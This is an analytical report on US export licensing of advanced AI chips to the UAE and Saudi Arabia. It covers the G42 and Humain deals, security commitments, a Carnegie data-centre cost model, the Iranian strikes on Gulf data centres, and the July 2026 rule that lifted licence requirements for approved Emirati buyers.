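A licence for 35,000 chips is best read as a first instalment. Washington could compare the running total with the thresholds at each further application, but it gave up that opportunity for the UAE when it ended the licence requirement in July 2026.

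### Who receives them

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy preferred that chips go to several competing companies rather than to one state-backed company. They thought a government would find it difficult to combine its companies' data centres to train one huge model, though it could still try. If a few companies were to get very large shipments, they wanted those companies to be subsidiaries of American companies or joint ventures with them, so that US officials could hold an American company responsible for misuse.

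The May plan for the UAE does fairly well here. American companies would have received four-fifths of the chips in the draft deal. The Commerce Department said the campus's computing power was for large American cloud companies and "approved cloud service providers", but did not say how a provider could win approval. Cloud companies, including American ones, also have limited knowledge of what their customers do with the chips.

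The November licences look worse, because both went to state-backed Gulf companies. Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* that Microsoft and Oracle had earlier received approvals for projects in the UAE, but these did not extend to G42. In Saudi Arabia, though, an American company may use much of the hardware. HUMAIN named xAI as its partner for the first 18,000 chips and said their joint data centres would help train future versions of Grok, xAI's model.

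That arrangement makes a Saudi rival to the leading American developers less likely, but it moves some training of a leading American model to Saudi Arabia. An American operator can reduce the risk of diversion while adding to the offshoring that the Foreign Policy article opposed.

### What protects the technology

The authors wanted legal guarantees from the host government and a reliable way to verify them. The table compares their main security terms with what the governments and companies had made public by November 2025.

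| Term the authors wanted | Public commitment |
|---|---|
| No owners, funding or equipment from China or other US adversaries | G42's promise to divest from Huawei; Humain's vow not to buy from it |
| National Security Agency guidance for large AI data centres, and federal contractor standards for unclassified data | "Robust US security standards" for the UAE campus, with no standard named |
| No remote training of advanced models by Chinese customers, and no remote military or intelligence use | Customer checks at the UAE campus, with no published rule on Chinese users |
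| US permission before a company re-exports or transfers chips | General promises to prevent diversion |
| Regular reports on chip location and security, and help with US investigations | "Reporting requirements" in the licences, with no details |

The authors did not want to bar every Chinese customer from Gulf data centres. They saw an advantage in keeping Chinese companies dependent on foreign cloud services, and feared that a complete ban would split the internet further.

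Too little is public to say whether the deals meet this standard. Secrecy alone doesn't count against them, because the authors had expected governments to keep many of the details private. Microsoft's Brad Smith said his company had to satisfy "very strict conditions" for its own Emirati licences, but the conditions for G42 and Humain may differ. When the Commerce Department announced the approvals for G42 and Humain, it said it was still "engaging with the companies" about the requirements, so some details may have been unsettled.

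Sacks has dismissed the worry about China as "bogus". The National (2026) reported that in March 2026, during Iran's attacks on the Gulf, he argued that Iran would not be bombing the UAE's data centres if they were serving China. The attacks are poor evidence about diversion, since Iran may target a building because of its American owner or its host country, regardless of who rents the chips inside. Chips can also be smuggled to China without the data centre's involvement. A source told Reuters in early 2025 that organised smugglers were moving AI chips to China from several countries, including the UAE.

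### What Washington got in return

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy gave high priority to limiting Gulf investment in China's AI and chip industries. Gulf sovereign wealth funds could put billions of dollars into Chinese companies, while American investors already faced restrictions on doing so. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also wanted partner governments to control exports of advanced technology to China and to limit investment by Chinese funds that might be seeking such technology. They said Washington could add other demands, such as an end to joint military exercises with China or limits on Huawei in 5G networks, but acknowledged that tying a chip deal to many other issues has drawbacks.

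Most of the Emirati concessions the White House announced were financial. The UAE agreed to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). This partly answers the fear of offshoring, provided that Emirati money pays for data centres that would not otherwise exist. The UAE also promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones. In exchange, it got access to chips and a joint effort to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States, which the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes in *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025).

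Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* describes Gulf money for American AI as an important opportunity. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned that headline investment figures often include projects already under way and tend to shrink under scrutiny. In March 2025, two months before the AI agreement, the UAE pledged $1.4 trillion over ten years. According to the White House, the UAE's total direct investment in the United States was $35 billion in 2023, a fortieth of the pledge. Saudi Arabia raised its pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion in November, when it signed an AI memorandum with Washington. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) says only that the memorandum protects American technology "from foreign influence".

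None of these published terms limits Gulf investment in Chinese AI or chip companies, unless the UAE's promise to align its security rules covers it.

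## Cost modelling, war damage and the 2026 rule change

The case for building AI data centres in the Gulf rests on power, money and fast construction. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates what such advantages are worth to a company choosing where to build. It models the finances of the same hypothetical data centre in ten countries, including the United States and the UAE but not Saudi Arabia. The paper appeared on 8 June, three months after Iran first struck data centres in the Gulf and a month before Washington let the largest Emirati buyers import chips without a licence.

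### How the model works

The imaginary data centre has 100 megawatts of power and runs on Nvidia's GB200 chips. A large cloud company pays for it from its own cash. For each country, the model adds up the costs of chips, buildings, electricity, staff and taxes, and sets them against twelve years of revenue. It then discounts future money by about 6 percent a year after inflation, because a dollar that arrives later is worth less:

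Value = CF₁ ÷ 1.06 + CF₂ ÷ 1.06² + … + (8 × E) ÷ 1.06ⁿ

CF is the cash left each year after costs and taxes, and E is average yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation. The last term is what the business is still worth in year n, when the twelve years of operation end.

The authors assume that a chip initially earns $10 an hour and is in use 70 percent of the time. At full capacity the centre then takes in nearly $200 million a month, which implies about 39,000 chips. That is close to the 35,000 that Washington licensed for G42 in November 2025.

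On these assumptions, an American data centre is worth roughly $10 billion. Opening a year late would cost it $543 million, compared with $441 million if electricity prices doubled and $338 million if it lost typical state tax breaks. The authors conclude that speed matters more than cheap power. Much of this result follows from the discount rate, since delaying $10 billion by a year at 6 percent reduces its present value by $566 million. The result therefore depends on assuming that a late data centre would eventually earn about as much as one that opened on time.

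### The UAE and the United States compared

Before accounting for the war, the UAE came first, with a value 3.5 percent above that of the second-placed United States. An Emirati project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation, compared with 24 for an American one and 42 for a German one. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first, while an American developer may have to deal with several utilities, regulators, landowners and local governments. The UAE's result is weak evidence about Saudi Arabia, because the rankings depend so heavily on each country's own timelines.

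Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute the UAE's lead largely to speed, but two months seem too short to explain it. In their US figures, a three-month delay costs about 1.8 percent. Other differences, such as taxes or construction costs, probably account for much of the gap. Some of it could come from the model's yearly accounting, which makes the cost of short delays uneven.

The UAE's two-month lead is uncertain. The Emirati figure draws heavily on one unfinished project, Stargate UAE. The research organisation Epoch AI expects the project's first phase, with 1.4 gigawatts of power, to be complete by January 2028. The American figure is based on 20 usable projects, which took an average of 13 months with on-site power and 25 with a grid connection. These averages were raised to 18 and 30 months, partly because the sample may favour fast projects and partly because grid queues are growing.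 Both reasons are sensible, but without the adjustment the overall American average would be 19 months, three months shorter than the UAE's.

Differences in revenue could also change the ranking. The model assumes that a data centre earns the same everywhere, but a 5 percent rise in revenue would increase a centre's value by about 8.5 percent. An American centre would need only about 2 percent more revenue to catch up with an Emirati one. The authors checked cloud prices and found that most of the ten countries fell within a 10 percent band, which leaves room for a 2 percent difference. The two countries are therefore best treated as roughly level.

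The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, reached a similar result by comparing costs alone. Its *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* estimates that building and running a 100-megawatt centre costs about the same in total in the UAE and the United States. The United States has cheaper energy, a more favourable climate and an established data centre industry, but buildings cost more there and permits take longer. The estimate omits differences in how long large centres take to connect to the grid, so it can't confirm or refute the Carnegie finding on speed.

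GovAI's finding on energy contradicts the common view that Gulf power is cheap. If it is right, American companies must have other reasons for building in the UAE. GovAI suggests subsidies, a hedge against delays at home, and business that comes with the investment. Microsoft's partnership with G42, which brought it a large cloud customer, fits the last reason.

### What the authors recommend for the Gulf

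Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to work with the Gulf states without relying on them too heavily. They would rather spread data centres across a coalition of democracies, using sources such as Canadian hydropower and Australian solar power. They also suggest export rules that favour coalition members, perhaps a version of the AI diffusion rule that Washington would negotiate with its allies rather than impose on them.

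Some of their reasons are practical. The six Gulf monarchies generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, against about 4,300 in the United States, and AI data centres are likely to need hundreds of terawatt-hours a year by 2030. Data centres in the Gulf would also be far from users in East Asia, and could not satisfy other countries' laws that require data to be stored domestically.

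The other reasons are political: the Gulf governments' ties to China, their interest in AI for surveillance, and the danger of war. None of these comes from the model, which measures an investor's return and, before the war, ranked the UAE first. The authors argue that companies may ignore risks that fall mainly on the United States. A better cost estimate could not show whether they do.

### The Iranian strikes

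Winter-Levy and his Carnegie colleague Christopher Chivvis had warned in the *Washington Post* on 22 July 2025 about the physical risk to data centres in the Middle East. In early March 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran's state news agency said the military had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American forces.

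Amazon's servers in both countries were still offline in July, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again that month, after a ceasefire collapsed. Iran's Revolutionary Guards had also threatened Stargate UAE in a video, though satellite images suggested construction there was continuing.

Three of the Carnegie researchers, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, contributed to that article, so they had a stake in the earlier warning. But the strikes do support its central point. Iran was willing to attack commercial data centres, and the attacks put them out of service for months. A few strikes in one war can't establish how often this will happen over the life of a building.

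*The Compute Coalition* estimates the financial effect in two scenarios:

| Scenario | Delay | Rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | Yearly war insurance, share of capital spending | UAE value compared with US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
| Prolonged war | 1 year | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower |

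The Just Security article uses the short-war case and describes its assumptions as relatively conservative, but the insurance rate looks low. According to one estimate cited in the modelling work, $100 million of Gulf war cover cost $5 million after the fighting began, nineteen times the earlier price. That 5 percent rate is ten times the one in the short-war case. The lower rate might still be realistic if owners insured only about a tenth of their investment, or if prices fell once the fighting stopped. The head of Constellation Energy, which supplies power to American data centres, asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could destroy. The question is fair, although his company would gain if developers stayed in the United States.

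Insurance can compensate Amazon for a ruined building, but it can't quickly replace the lost computing power. That loss would matter most to the US government if American AI companies came to depend on the Gulf.

### The case that the Gulf's advantages survive

In *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions*, Soliman (2026) objects to the view in Washington that the strikes exposed a catastrophic mistake and that AI work should move somewhere safer. Alexander (2026) had taken a similar position in April in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, a working paper for Rice University's Baker Institute. Bhakta (2026) reported that at a Carnegie event in May, Georgia Adamson, by then at the Institute for Progress, still thought the Gulf's capital and energy could make it attractive for large data centres.

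The Carnegie model gives this side some support. In its short-war scenario, the UAE is less than 2 percent behind the United States, and even in the prolonged scenario it ranks sixth of ten, ahead of four countries that Iran has not attacked. The Just Security article accepts that the Gulf still offers cheap energy and governments determined to invest.

Skilled workers may be harder to keep than energy or capital. According to a workforce report the article cites, the UAE educated only about 15 percent of its AI specialists, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia and nearly 70 percent in the United States. Many of the UAE's specialists could therefore leave if the war dragged on.

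Saudi Arabia's Humain was still attracting partners after the July strikes. A paper from the Washington Institute, an American think tank on the Middle East, cites Humain's partnership with the cloud company Together AI, announced on 31 August. The paper also describes a threat that air and missile defences can reduce but not remove. That favours spreading important work over several regions, in which case the Gulf could still have a large industry but would not be indispensable.

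### What the July 2026 rule changed

The Commerce Department published its new rule for the UAE on 14 July 2026, effective 10 July. The rule removed the country from groups D:3 and D:4, which carry restrictions related to chemical, biological and missile technology, and placed it in group A:5, alongside close American allies.

BIS was enforcing the general chip licence requirement only for certain country groups, so leaving D:4 would have freed every ordinary buyer in the UAE. BIS prevented this by keeping the requirement for the UAE by name and then exempting a list of approved buyers. The list also governs Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), an exception that lets exporters send certain military, space and industrial goods without individual licences. The text in the Federal Register produces these results:

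| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips | Other goods under STA |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Eligible |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 | Not eligible |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence | Eligible |
| MGX | Licence needed, with a promise of favourable review | Not eligible |
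| All others | Licence needed | Not eligible |

The government's approval does not cover state-owned corporations, so the telecoms company e&, which has worked with Huawei, still needs a licence. A company that wants to join the list can ask BIS, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The departments of Defense and Energy, which can object to ordinary licences, have no role in this procedure.

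*BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) concludes that the rule "does not generally ease" chip exports to the UAE, while the Carnegie analysis describes near-unfettered access for the government and G42. Morgan Lewis is right about the country as a whole, but the exempt buyers include G42 as well as OpenAI and Oracle, the two companies that will run Stargate UAE. The licence requirement has therefore largely gone for the projects that matter most.

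The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justifies the change by citing the UAE's status as a major defence partner, its support for the American campaign against Iran and its commitment to preventing diversion. The rule adds that the bureau has an export control officer in the country, and it values Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. That value is hard to reconcile with the White House's figure of $35 billion for 2023, unless it includes other assets or pledges.

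### What Washington gave up and what it got

Under the November 2025 licences, the Commerce Department could attach security and reporting conditions to each shipment. G42 can now import more chips without accepting new conditions like these. The Just Security article warns that the limits on Chinese customers' remote access are also gone, because Washington had imposed them through the licences, and that the United States will know less about how Emirati data centres protect model weights.

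BIS can still require a licence when an exporter knows that chips are going to a prohibited use, military or otherwise, and companies headquartered in China still need one in the UAE. Every end user of an exempt shipment must be on the approved list. But the rule sets no condition on customers who rent computing power over the internet, so the critics' concern about remote access still applies. They can show that the change removed a barrier to Chinese customers' access, but not that any of those customers have gained access since.

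In return, the UAE reaffirmed its 2025 promise to match its own data centres with investment in American ones. Emirati officials also reportedly promised that G42 would become a US company, with mostly American owners. That could give Washington more authority over it, but the rule does not define a "US company". The Just Security article found no visible concession on relations with China or Russia.

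The article also points to a possible conflict of interest. Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42, had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency business founded by the families of Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. The purchase is a good reason for Congress to investigate, but it doesn't prove why the administration acted, since the UAE's support in the war could also explain it.

The rule does badly on the four tests that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed in 2025. On chip numbers, it sets no maximum. The November allocation of 35,000 chips was enough for about 100 megawatts, so G42 would pass their threshold of 400,000 H100-equivalents after filling roughly 460 megawatts of data-centre capacity. G42 may now legally buy millions of chips, as critics say, but one million would need nearly three gigawatts. Electricity and construction will probably limit its purchases before April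 2027.

Eight American companies can now compete in the UAE without waiting for licences, as the two authors would have wanted, but so can a state-backed company, and the Emirati armed forces can also buy chips. Security depends more on G42's promises than it did under licences. The concessions are weak unless G42's change of ownership gives American officials real control.

### Deliveries, rivals and the April 2027 deadline

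The rule change does not guarantee that Gulf companies will receive or buy enough chips to fill their data centres. Before July, G42 had received only a "first batch" of undisclosed size, while Humain had received at least some chips in December 2025. The Just Security article also reported signs of weaker demand for the most advanced chips. Gulf companies were signing more deals to apply existing AI, such as G42's work on banking tools with Santander, and Saudi officials had begun to stress applications over training new models even before the war.

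The article predicted that Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states would ask for the same treatment as the UAE, and Morgan Lewis expects the rule to be the template. On 14 July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the AI diffusion rule. Without a general policy, each government has good reason to seek its own exemption. The UAE's example suggests that wartime loyalty may matter more than keeping a distance from China.

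The critics also predicted closer scrutiny if Congress changed hands in November 2026. The next fixed date is 6 April 2027, when the exemption for G42 and Core42 expires unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Washington could then ask again for the security terms it did not publicly obtain in July, though BIS could also extend the exemption without asking for them.
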